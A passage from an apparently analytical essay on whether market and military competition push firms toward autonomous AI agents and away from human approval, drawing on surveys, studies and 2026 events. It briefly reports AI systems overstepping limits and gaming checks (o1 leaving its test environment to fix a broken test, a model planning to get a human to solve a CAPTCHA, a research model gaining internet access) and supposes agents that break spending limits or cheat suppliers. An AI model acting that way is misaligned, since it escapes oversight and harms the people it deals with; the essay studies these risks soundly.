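The refund check example assumed that the reviewer catches four mistakes in five. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent, as in these results, the average mistake would have to cost more than about $1,100, instead of $187.50, before the check paid for itself. A shop's reviewers might catch many more, since the testers were working on other people's projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Still, the decline over a session is what we would expect from Gwern's account of overseers becoming less effective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi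 (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over the longer term, extended use of AI wears down the mental abilities that oversight needs, and that the design of current agents makes this worse.

Since August, Anthropic's automated check has been the default for most individual and team subscribers, though not at first for large companies. Users who never change their settings therefore no longer approve each action, even though they did not choose to stop. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its agent goes back to asking for permission if the check blocks it three times in a row.

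People pay attention to bigger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This fits Drexler's expectation that people will give up tactical decisions before strategic ones.

Programming is also unusual in that it accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, far more than any other field. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million of those actions, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't see any checks that customers had added elsewhere. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), presumably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

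The use of AI agents is spreading quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents more than doubled in the months after late 2025. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers and found a sharp rise in the use of agents at work. But most organisations still limited what the agents could do alone (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

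Some companies have become more cautious. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks businesses whether agents may change live software based on automated tests, with no human review. Among businesses using autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or were preparing to within a year fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent, possibly because 61 per cent of the companies that test AI systems before release had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

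The August survey had only 140 respondents, all volunteers, and the July survey had different respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain. But the change shows how the pressure to remove human checks could reverse. A company that finds its automated tests unreliable has to raise its estimate of p, the chance of a mistake, and the human check becomes worth its cost again.

### Whether adopters gain on their rivals

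Open-source software allows something close to the fair test, because outsiders can see a project's whole history. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) matched projects that began to accept code from autonomous agents with similar projects that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed from month to month. They also separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from those whose programmers already used an AI assistant inside their editing software. The latter projects matter more for the prevalence claim, because they moved from something like a tool to an agent.

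| Average change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes submitted (commits) | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automated quality checks | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

In the second group, only the rise in complexity was clearly distinguishable from chance. More complex code is harder to maintain, so some of the harm comes later. These projects had a short burst of extra activity, but by the sixth month they were adding less code than they would have without agents, according to the comparison. Most of the gain from AI therefore seems to have come with the first tool, whichever kind it was.

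The result is somewhat dated. Most of the projects adopted agents in the middle of 2025, and the data end that November, just before the improvement that Karpathy described. The second group also had only 117 projects. In open-source work, a maintainer usually decides whether to accept an agent's contribution, so the study measures the effect of letting agents write code, not of letting them approve it.

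An earlier study of the programming assistant Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), used the same method. Projects that adopted Cursor worked much faster for a while, but warnings rose by 30 per cent and complexity by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which summarises those figures, reports smaller losses of quality in projects that keep written instructions for their agents in the project's files. If the instructions cause this difference, a project can do better by limiting its agents than by leaving them unrestricted.

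The closest comparison to the two retailers comes from Anthropic. Among business customers, users who switched to the automated check submitted about 25 per cent more batches of finished code than users who didn't. Both groups had the same agent, and only the approvals differed. However, users chose their own setting, and those with the most work had the most reason to stop approving every step.

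Most evidence on whole firms concerns AI in general rather than agents. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, find that American firms that invested more in AI became more productive. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* puts the effect at roughly one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year between 2018 and 2024 for a firm with AI investment one standard deviation higher. Over six years such a firm would gain about 6 per cent on an average competitor, which is enough to matter in a business with thin margins. But Babina and colleagues trace the gain to know-how that firms build up by employing people with AI skills, and most of the period came before agents worked well.

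Executives report smaller effects. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of American firms, describes adoption as widespread but shallow, with measured gains lagging behind those executives perceive. In another survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90 per cent of firms reported no measurable change in headcount from AI over three years, according to AI News (2026). People Matters reports that 56 per cent of the 4,454 chief executives surveyed by the accounting firm PwC had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and that 12 per cent had seen both.

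Even among developers, the share who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, according to the software company Atlassian. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) adds that engineering managers spend more time than developers do on managing and correcting AI output, so some of the checking has apparently moved to more senior people.

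In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), the economist Kevin Bryan gives a reason why results could be weak even if the pressure is strong. He argues that an employee can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but a firm has to reorganise before it can use an agent well, and its customers, suppliers and regulators have to accept what the agent does. An agent might negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anyone could understand, but a person may still have to sign it, and it isn't clear that they should be liable for terms they couldn't fully read. Bryan compares this to electricity on farms, where farmers could replace their gas lamps almost at once, but the larger gains came from pumps and dams, which took decades.

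If Bryan is right, the pressure on established firms may come from new firms that never had human approvals to remove. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to be the normal participants in some markets from the start, while existing markets change task by task. The surveys above would miss almost all of the pressure from new firms, because they cover only what established firms report about their own results.

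### When a human check makes the result worse

Removing a person from a decision can save money, and it may also improve the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

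The result depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Apparently, people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override good advice.

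In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as the employee at the cautious retailer does. The findings therefore apply quite directly to approvals. As an AI improves at a task, the situation becomes less like the bird case and more like the hotel case, and human approval goes from improving decisions to making them worse.

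A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind behind current agents. AI agents found, read and coded the studies, and people checked small samples. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI did separate parts of the job, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. A firm that wants to keep human judgement might do better to give its employees their own part of the work than to have them make the final decision on everything.

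In tests on longer tasks, agents tend to do better when a person is involved. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared agents working alone with agents in an equal partnership with a human participant. Most of the capable agents did better in the partnership, succeeding at some tasks they had failed alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems for using websites and other software that also worked better with a person in the loop.

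The two sets of results probably differ because the people had different things to contribute. Someone who judges a hotel review sees the same text as the AI and can offer only a second opinion. Someone who works with an agent on a long task can tell it what the customer wants, which file is out of date or whether an action is allowed. Liang's model leaves decisions of this kind to people. A refund reviewer who can phone the customer therefore has more to contribute than one who, like the hotel judges, only reads the same text as the AI.

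People might also learn to check better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 figures and found that most had not told participants how their decisions turned out. Humans and AI together performed somewhat better in the studies that did, though this finding is tentative. Many workplaces don't give this feedback either, and an employee who never hears which approved refunds were fraudulent has little chance to improve.

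A person may be removed from a decision even when keeping them involved gives better results. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will accept slightly worse decisions from agents if doing so saves a lot of time and money. The 2024 and 2026 analyses compare performance but leave out the wages of the person involved, so they can understate the pressure to remove people where the AI is nearly as good.

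In chess and high-frequency trading, human involvement in decisions became a handicap years ago. This was soon obvious because the results of games and trades are quick and clear. Most businesses take longer to find out whether human involvement makes their decisions worse, if they find out at all.

An authority can loosen oversight without waiting for competition to do it, as Utah has done in medicine. A state-approved pilot that began there on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the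 skin. Another company's AI was already renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state.

The short list keeps L, the loss from a mistake, small. The stages are meant to show that p is small too, but the evidence they provide is limited. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the physician found none in 500 cases, the limit would be 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the physician catches every error, but the Claude Code testers suggest that reviewers get worse as the number of requests grows. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably appear only after the physician had begun checking just a sample of cases.

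Utah's regulators, not Nolla's competitors, decided when each check would end, and they can presumably restore it. But a company that reaches the last stage will have much lower costs than a clinic that employs a doctor for every prescription. If patients prefer the cheaper service, other states and companies will have a reason to do the same.

### Weapons that finish the task alone

In war, the enemy can attack the link between a machine and its human operator, a problem that rarely arises in shops. A pilot who steers a drone by radio needs to receive its pictures and send it commands. A jammer blocks both with radio noise, often when the drone is close to its target and has little time to recover. If software on board can follow a target the pilot has already chosen, the drone doesn't need the link for the last part of the flight.

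Such software can be worth having even if it is much less accurate than a pilot. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 70 per cent of attacks, a pilot with a working link hits 80 per cent of the time, and a drone that loses its pilot always misses. Only 24 per cent of the drones will hit. If software takes over when the link is lost and hits half the time, the total rises to 59 per cent, so the army needs fewer than half as many drones for each hit. The advantage grows as the enemy jams more attacks.

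This removes a person from the end of an attack but not from the choice of target. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A drone that chases the tank its pilot picked doesn't meet this definition, but one that loses its first target and looks for another might. Jamming favours both kinds of drone because it cuts them off from their pilots.

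The need for speed adds to the pressure to remove humans from decisions, as in missile defence. One of the Pentagon's AI projects, Swarm Forge, is meant to develop new ways of fighting with and against AI. Breaking Defense suggests that this could include using AI to coordinate defences against missiles and drone swarms faster than people can. Another project, Agent Network, will build semi-autonomous agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

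Ukraine and Russia have gone further in practice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reports that both already use software that selects targets and directs forces. It argues that the United States should close the gap, and stresses that people on a battlefield are extremely expensive and vulnerable. The United States hasn't lost to a more autonomous opponent, so the pressure on it comes from watching two other armies learn in combat.

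The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. With other spending on drones and on defences against them, the total came to nearly $74 billion. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planners want Congress to authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

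These plans are stronger evidence of demand for drones than of a decision to let them choose targets. The memo tasks the command with supplying cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Cheap drones can still have human pilots, but an army that buys drones by the hundred thousand will soon run short of pilots. Each pilot will then have to supervise several drones or let them operate on their own.

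Much of the AI that American forces use still fits the definition of a tool. The Maven system, which every regional command has, shows commanders information on a digital map. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon moved to give Maven permanent funding, to speed up decisions and link sensors more closely to weapons. Commanders who use such a system still make the decisions, but they have less time to make them once other forces have equally fast systems.

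In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether the autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. Civilian harm is the one part of L that neither speed nor jamming gives an army a reason to reduce.

### A buyer that penalised a restriction

Developers can also try to keep people in military decisions by attaching conditions to what they sell. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

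The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's security argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a risk.

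This is an unusually open case of selection against a restriction. The Pentagon, a large customer, punished a supplier for refusing to allow a use, and other developers could see what they might lose by setting a similar condition. But the Pentagon is only one buyer, and a company with many other customers can survive such punishment. A small firm that sold mainly to armed forces would find it harder to refuse.

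The case is also relevant to Boudry and Friederich's argument. The Pentagon wanted a machine that would follow its orders without the developer's limits, not a disobedient one. This is domestication by a buyer whose purposes the developer rejected.

### Attempts to slow down

Leading developers can pause their work despite competition. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An earlier pause, announced in August, covered some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

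The pause shows that an alarming enough event can outweigh competitive pressure even when rivals carry on, but it doesn't show for how long. An eleven-day pause shortens a developer's lead by at most eleven days, and a company might accept that for much the same reason that an airline grounds a fleet after a fault. A year-long pause would be much harder to accept.

Developers have sought longer restraint through cooperation with one another. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Plumb notes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then expressed support for greater caution. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next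 Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Anthropic offered to cooperate but criticised the use of perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's co-founder Jared Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Laboratories would also turn to more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without improving its prediction of text. They would then keep competing on whatever the agreement did not measure. The proposal is evidence of competitive pressure as well as of resistance to it, because people who thought they could safely hold back alone would have less need for an agreement.

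Competition law makes such agreements riskier. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise against promises that would let the companies slow down together.

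Governments have the same difficulty with weapons, and no court has authority over them. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both would rather keep the option of using such weapons than rely on the other's promise not to. The experts have two years to produce a text, which makes it due more than a year after the Pentagon's new command is scheduled to begin operating.

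## Whether the pressure is independent of the training method

Jamming gives an army a reason to let drones finish attacks alone, and doctors' wages give a clinic a reason to automate prescriptions. Neither reason depends on how a developer trained the system. But wanting an agent doesn't ensure that anyone can build a good one. The claim that competition favours agents whatever the training method is therefore partly about *demand*, or what autonomy is worth to a buyer, and partly about *supply*, or whether developers can build agents, of what kind and at what cost.

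Suppose a retailer sends its suppliers 400 orders a day, and employees on $30 an hour spend three minutes approving each one. The approvals cost $600 a day, and a system that orders without them saves that money whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. But the training method can affect how much the system's mistakes cost. If 1 per cent of orders contain a mistake that the employees would have caught, at an average cost of $200, dropping the approvals loses $800 a day and the retailer should keep them. If another method produces a system that makes such mistakes in only 0.25 per cent of orders, the loss falls to $200 a day and the retailer should drop the approvals.

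Gwern allows for this by predicting that buyers will prefer agents to tools "unless they’re considerably worse". Whether agents are considerably worse depends on what developers can supply.

### Survival without foresight

The argument that the pressure is independent of the training method comes from economics. Critics had long objected that real firms don't calculate how to maximise profit, as textbooks assume they do. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could still predict which firms would prosper, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear. It doesn't matter "through what process of reasoning or motivation" a firm came to make a profit, and the survivors can look like shrewd profit-seekers even if they were only lucky.

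He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might praise their foresight. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed course.

Alchian also argued that questionnaires can miss this kind of change. Even if every manager says that their firm didn't adjust its workforce when wages rose, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and tend to outlast the others. The same could happen with approvals. Suppose retailers that don't require them make half of all sales and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 5 per cent. After ten years they would make 61 per cent of sales, even if every manager truthfully told a survey that their own firm's policy hadn't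 changed.

The argument for independence is that if a firm's reasoning doesn't matter to its survival, the way its software learned shouldn't matter either, provided the results are the same. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Alchian himself wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends on both the probability that someone will try it and the probability that it will survive if tried. He also stressed that firms need only beat their actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Competition will therefore favour a mediocre tool if that is the best system on sale.

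### Variants that exist and persist

Milton Friedman made a bolder version of the argument in 1953. He thought natural selection justified treating firms as if they maximised profits, even if they acted from habit or by chance. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* calls Alchian's version much milder, because it predicts only that relatively good firms will survive.

The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral work, which he published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an evolving industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he says these models showed that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. Selection can work only on variants that exist and persist.

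*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) states the first condition, that selection can pick out a profit-maximising firm only if one exists. In 2015 a retailer might have paid millions for an agent that could negotiate with suppliers by email, but no developer could have sold it one. Winter came to think the deepest fault in the textbook account was that it takes a firm's options as given, when they depend on what people have learned to make so far.

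Persistence matters because a firm that grows after a lucky decision is no more likely to decide well next time. A hand-written ordering program will follow the same rules next month, but a language model may answer the same email differently each time, and its developer may replace it before then. If luck explains most of the difference between two agents' results, a retailer gains little by copying the more profitable one.

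Luck can also last for years. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the first winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Anyone who met only those players might think the leaders had a system for winning. Rivals could make the same mistake about the first retailers to prosper with autonomous purchasing if they don't also count the retailers that tried it and failed.

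Even a persistent variant with the highest average profit may not win. Dutta and Radner, cited by Blume and Easley, found that the rules that maximise expected profit do not maximise the chance of long-term survival, since a run of losses can bankrupt a firm that pays out too much of its earnings. Suppose autonomous purchasing adds 1 percentage point to a retailer's annual growth but carries a 2 per cent annual risk of an error that ruins it. As a group, retailers that adopt it will slowly lose ground to otherwise identical retailers that don't. Systems trained by different methods may make such errors at very different rates, even if they perform equally well in an ordinary month.

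Blume and Easley's own models show that efficient firms can lose out to inefficient ones when prices respond to what firms do. For example, an agent might save a retailer money by catching suppliers' overnight discounts, but suppliers may stop offering them once every retailer has such an agent, though the retailer would still save on wages.

### One purchasing department, four systems

The retailer could automate its purchasing with any of four kinds of system. One is "Scientist AI", a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

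| System | What the retailer gains from autonomy | What autonomy costs to add | Where the goals come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | Routine orders go out without approval | Very little, but programmers must foresee each situation | Rules and cost figures that programmers wrote |
| Text predictor in a loop | Emails and unusual orders need no approval either | Little for the loop, more for testing and mistakes | The retailer's instructions and patterns in human writing |
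| Model trained by reinforcement learning | The system can also handle long jobs, such as negotiating a contract | A great deal during training, little afterwards | Whatever behaviour the reward encouraged |
| Scientist AI | Orders based on its forecasts go out without approval | A short program for simple choices, and the loss of a safeguard | The scoring rule in the added program |

The planner needs only simple arithmetic. If the shop sells 40 kettles a day, delivery takes five days and the manager wants 60 in reserve, the planner orders more when stock falls to 260. Nobody has to approve the orders, so it is an agent, though a very narrow one. Firms have used programs like this for decades, which shows that the demand for autonomy doesn't depend on machine learning. But if a supplier reports that its factory has flooded, a planner with no rule for floods will keep sending it orders.

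A text predictor can read that email. To make it an agent, a programmer writes a program that gives the model the retailer's instructions, the stock figures and a list of available commands. The model predicts the text that comes next, which might include a command to ask another supplier for a price. The program carries out the command, adds the reply to the text and runs the model again. It keeps doing this until the model produces a message that the job is finished.

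The loop costs little to run, but mistakes accumulate. If the model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete a 50-step job correctly only 36 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 95 per cent of the time. A retailer with the weaker model may want an agent just as much but have good reason not to use one.

Reinforcement learning can improve those odds by giving the model practice at whole jobs, including recovery from its own errors. The developer has to build simulated suppliers, choose a reward and run a very large number of trials, but it pays for this only once. If development costs $50 million and 10,000 retailers split the bill equally, each pays $5,000 and recovers it within nine days by saving $600 a day on approvals. A job that only twenty firms need done might never justify the expense. The reward is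 also a new source of goals. If the simulated suppliers never object to late payment, the model may learn to pay late without being told to.

Scientist AI would answer questions such as how likely the shop is to run out of kettles if it orders 300. Suppose it gives a 30 per cent chance with 300 and a 5 per cent chance with 500. If running out costs $1,000 and the extra kettles cost $150 to store, the expected cost is $300 for the smaller order and $200 for the larger one. A few lines of code could compare these costs and send the order for 500. That code would give the combined system a goal and make it an agent, even though the predictor itself would still have no goal.

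This works only when there are few options to compare. With 200 possible orders for each of five products, there are 320 billion combinations, so the program would need an efficient way to search them. That might require a learned planner, with goals or habits that the predictor doesn't have. The buyer would also give up the property that made Scientist AI attractive. Its training doesn't prevent this, so its owner, its developer or the law has to.

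Bengio also wants to use such a system as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. This could make AI safer, but it would also strengthen the commercial case for agents, even though the predictor itself has no goals. If a guardrail stopped three-quarters of the mistakes that cost the retailer $800 a day, the loss would fall to $200 a day, and the retailer could save money by dropping its human approvals.

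### How language models became agents

Language models are a real test of what happens to a system that developers did not train to act. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict text. Within weeks, someone had connected it to a command line to see whether it could run a computer by itself. Developers soon gave other models access to the live internet, and start-ups such as Adept set out to turn language models into agents. In 2023 a free program called AutoGPT, which ran a model in a loop, attracted much attention, although it often got stuck.

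So people wanted agents, and tried to build them from predictors, years before the results were good. Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025, five and a half years after the first experiments with GPT-3. In the meantime, developers changed how they trained models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of its o1 model, released in 2024, and developers later trained models on long tasks that involved using software.

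This history supports the demand half of the claim well, since people wanted agents even though GPT-3 wasn't trained to be one. It also shows that demand can change the training method. When loops around predictors proved unreliable, developers had a commercial reason to train models to act. A method that produces only good tools may not stay dominant, even if it was the natural place to start. But the history also suggests that the training method affects the supply of agents, because otherwise developers would have had little reason to add reinforcement learning.

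If Anyone Builds It makes a stronger claim about supply, that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. One of its examples is o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In another, an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. These cases show that initiative can appear without a specific request for it. But Boudry's example of chess programs shows that an AI can also become more effective without gaining initiative.

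All these language models also share their first stage of training, on human writing, which is full of people making plans and carrying them out. Gwern regarded the danger of planners hidden inside tools as mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to imitate agents so well after learning only to predict text. A model trained only on weather records would have no such examples to imitate, so running it in a loop would not enable it to do a purchasing manager's job.

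Many companies now sell agents, but they borrow one another's methods and train on much the same text, so success at five of them is closer to one test than to five. Their shared approach may also dominate partly because it started early. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models of competing organisations in which a weaker strategy can hold off a stronger one if it becomes established early enough. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were developed differently, but they learned by acting from the beginning, so they aren't evidence about whether tools tend to turn into agents.

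### How much of the ability comes from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't insist on keeping humans in every decision. He disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks prediction on a fixed body of data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, and he calls a model trained this way an "intelligence forklift". In a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, he says, the forklift accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation, and a light "adapter" made it useful. A stock-trading agent built on such a model would have the same structure.

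Barak's main argument is that 3.6 trillion training steps would take too long if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each one. At one second per action, they would take about 114,000 years. A hundred thousand copies working in parallel could finish in a little over a year, and simulated actions can be much faster than real ones, so the delay doesn't rule out this kind of training. But training on text that people have already written avoids the wait.

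On this view, agency is a thin layer on top of an ability that came from elsewhere. That makes the prevalence claim more plausible, because such a layer is easy to add. It also suggests that a developer could replace a layer with bad goals and keep most of the model's intelligence. However, a small share of the computation can have a large effect on behaviour, just as a driver controls a forklift while supplying little of its force. The 99.9 per cent figure is also out of date, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5. And as agents produce more of the text that future models learn from, prediction alone will increasingly teach models to act like agents.

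Barak's view challenges Gwern's argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Gwern bases it on the idea that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", and introduces agents as systems trained by reinforcement learning and tools as systems limited to other kinds of learning. On those definitions, an argument that agents beat tools is partly an argument that one training method beats the others, so it can't also show that the method is irrelevant. Gwern does count imitation of recorded behaviour as reinforcement learning, which would include GPT-3, but then the argument covers more methods only because "reinforcement learning" is defined more broadly.

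Gwern also says that the benefits of choosing apply to most approaches to AI, and some of the examples support this. A medical trial in which researchers check the results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Statisticians write the stopping rule by hand, so the gain doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or any other learning by the program. But a stopping rule has a very narrow goal, and following one gives a program no general advantage over a tool in running a business.

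The two writers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That fits the development of language models, which learned about the world mostly by prediction and then learned to act more reliably through practice. A firm that wants autonomous AI therefore has a reason to pay for both kinds of training.

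### What survives a change of method

The value of autonomy to a buyer survives almost unchanged, because it comes from wages, delays and failed radio links.

The prediction that agents will become common still holds for jobs where at least one affordable method can produce agents that are reliable enough. Many jobs already meet that condition, and developers have a strong incentive to look for methods that work for others. Alchian's argument doesn't guarantee that they will succeed for every job, or that a method that works for repairing software will work for running a hospital.

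Predictions about the agents' goals do not transfer as easily from one training method to another. A programmer can read the planner's goals in its code, but a predictor in a loop may imitate a careful buyer or a corrupt one, depending on its instructions and what it learned from text. Training with rewards can teach a model a shortcut that appears in neither its instructions nor the text. Models can differ even when their developers use broadly similar methods. In an experiment in which language-model agents could donate to one another under the same rules, cooperation grew with some models but not others. Selection might still push all these systems towards the same harmful behaviour, but only if each method produces some variants with that behaviour, the behaviour persists when operators copy the system, and it is profitable. A retailer can therefore expect its rivals to automate their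 purchasing without knowing how anyone will train the software, but it can't infer from this whether their agents will cheat suppliers.

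## When selection for agency would bring misalignment with it

Suppose training leaves 2 per cent of purchasing agents with a tendency to cheat suppliers, and the cheats save their owners no more money than honest agents do. If competition raises the number of agents from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of cheats rises from 20 to 2,000. Suppliers now have a serious problem, but the share of cheats is still 2 per cent because the number of honest agents has grown just as fast.

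The misalignment claim therefore does not follow from the prevalence claim alone. Autonomy can spread through a whole industry without changing the goals of the systems that have it. Autonomy can still make bad goals more harmful, because no employee is there to reject an order that would cheat a supplier. Competition may explain why there would be many agents with wide permissions, but how often training gives them bad goals needs its own evidence. Carlsmith gave separate probabilities to the incentives for building such systems and the difficulty of aligning them.

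For competition to raise the rate itself, it has to give misaligned agents an advantage or protect them from correction. Any of four further premises could supply this:

1. The traits that make an agent effective tend to come with a readiness to break rules.
2. Buyers choose agents by how well they appear to behave.
3. Agents do better when they benefit their owners at other people's expense.
4. Competition leads organisations to check their agents less carefully.

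### When effective agents also break more rules

An agent that looks for another way when its first attempt fails will finish more jobs. The same persistence may lead it to look for a way round a spending limit. If the two tendencies are correlated, a retailer that keeps its most effective agents will get more rule-breaking without wanting it.

Poultry breeders have had this problem. More than twenty years of selection raised egg production in one commercial strain, but deaths from pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold, according to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the ones that injure the others, so breeding from them can reduce total egg production. People controlled the hens' reproduction throughout, so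 domestication alone did not prevent this side effect.

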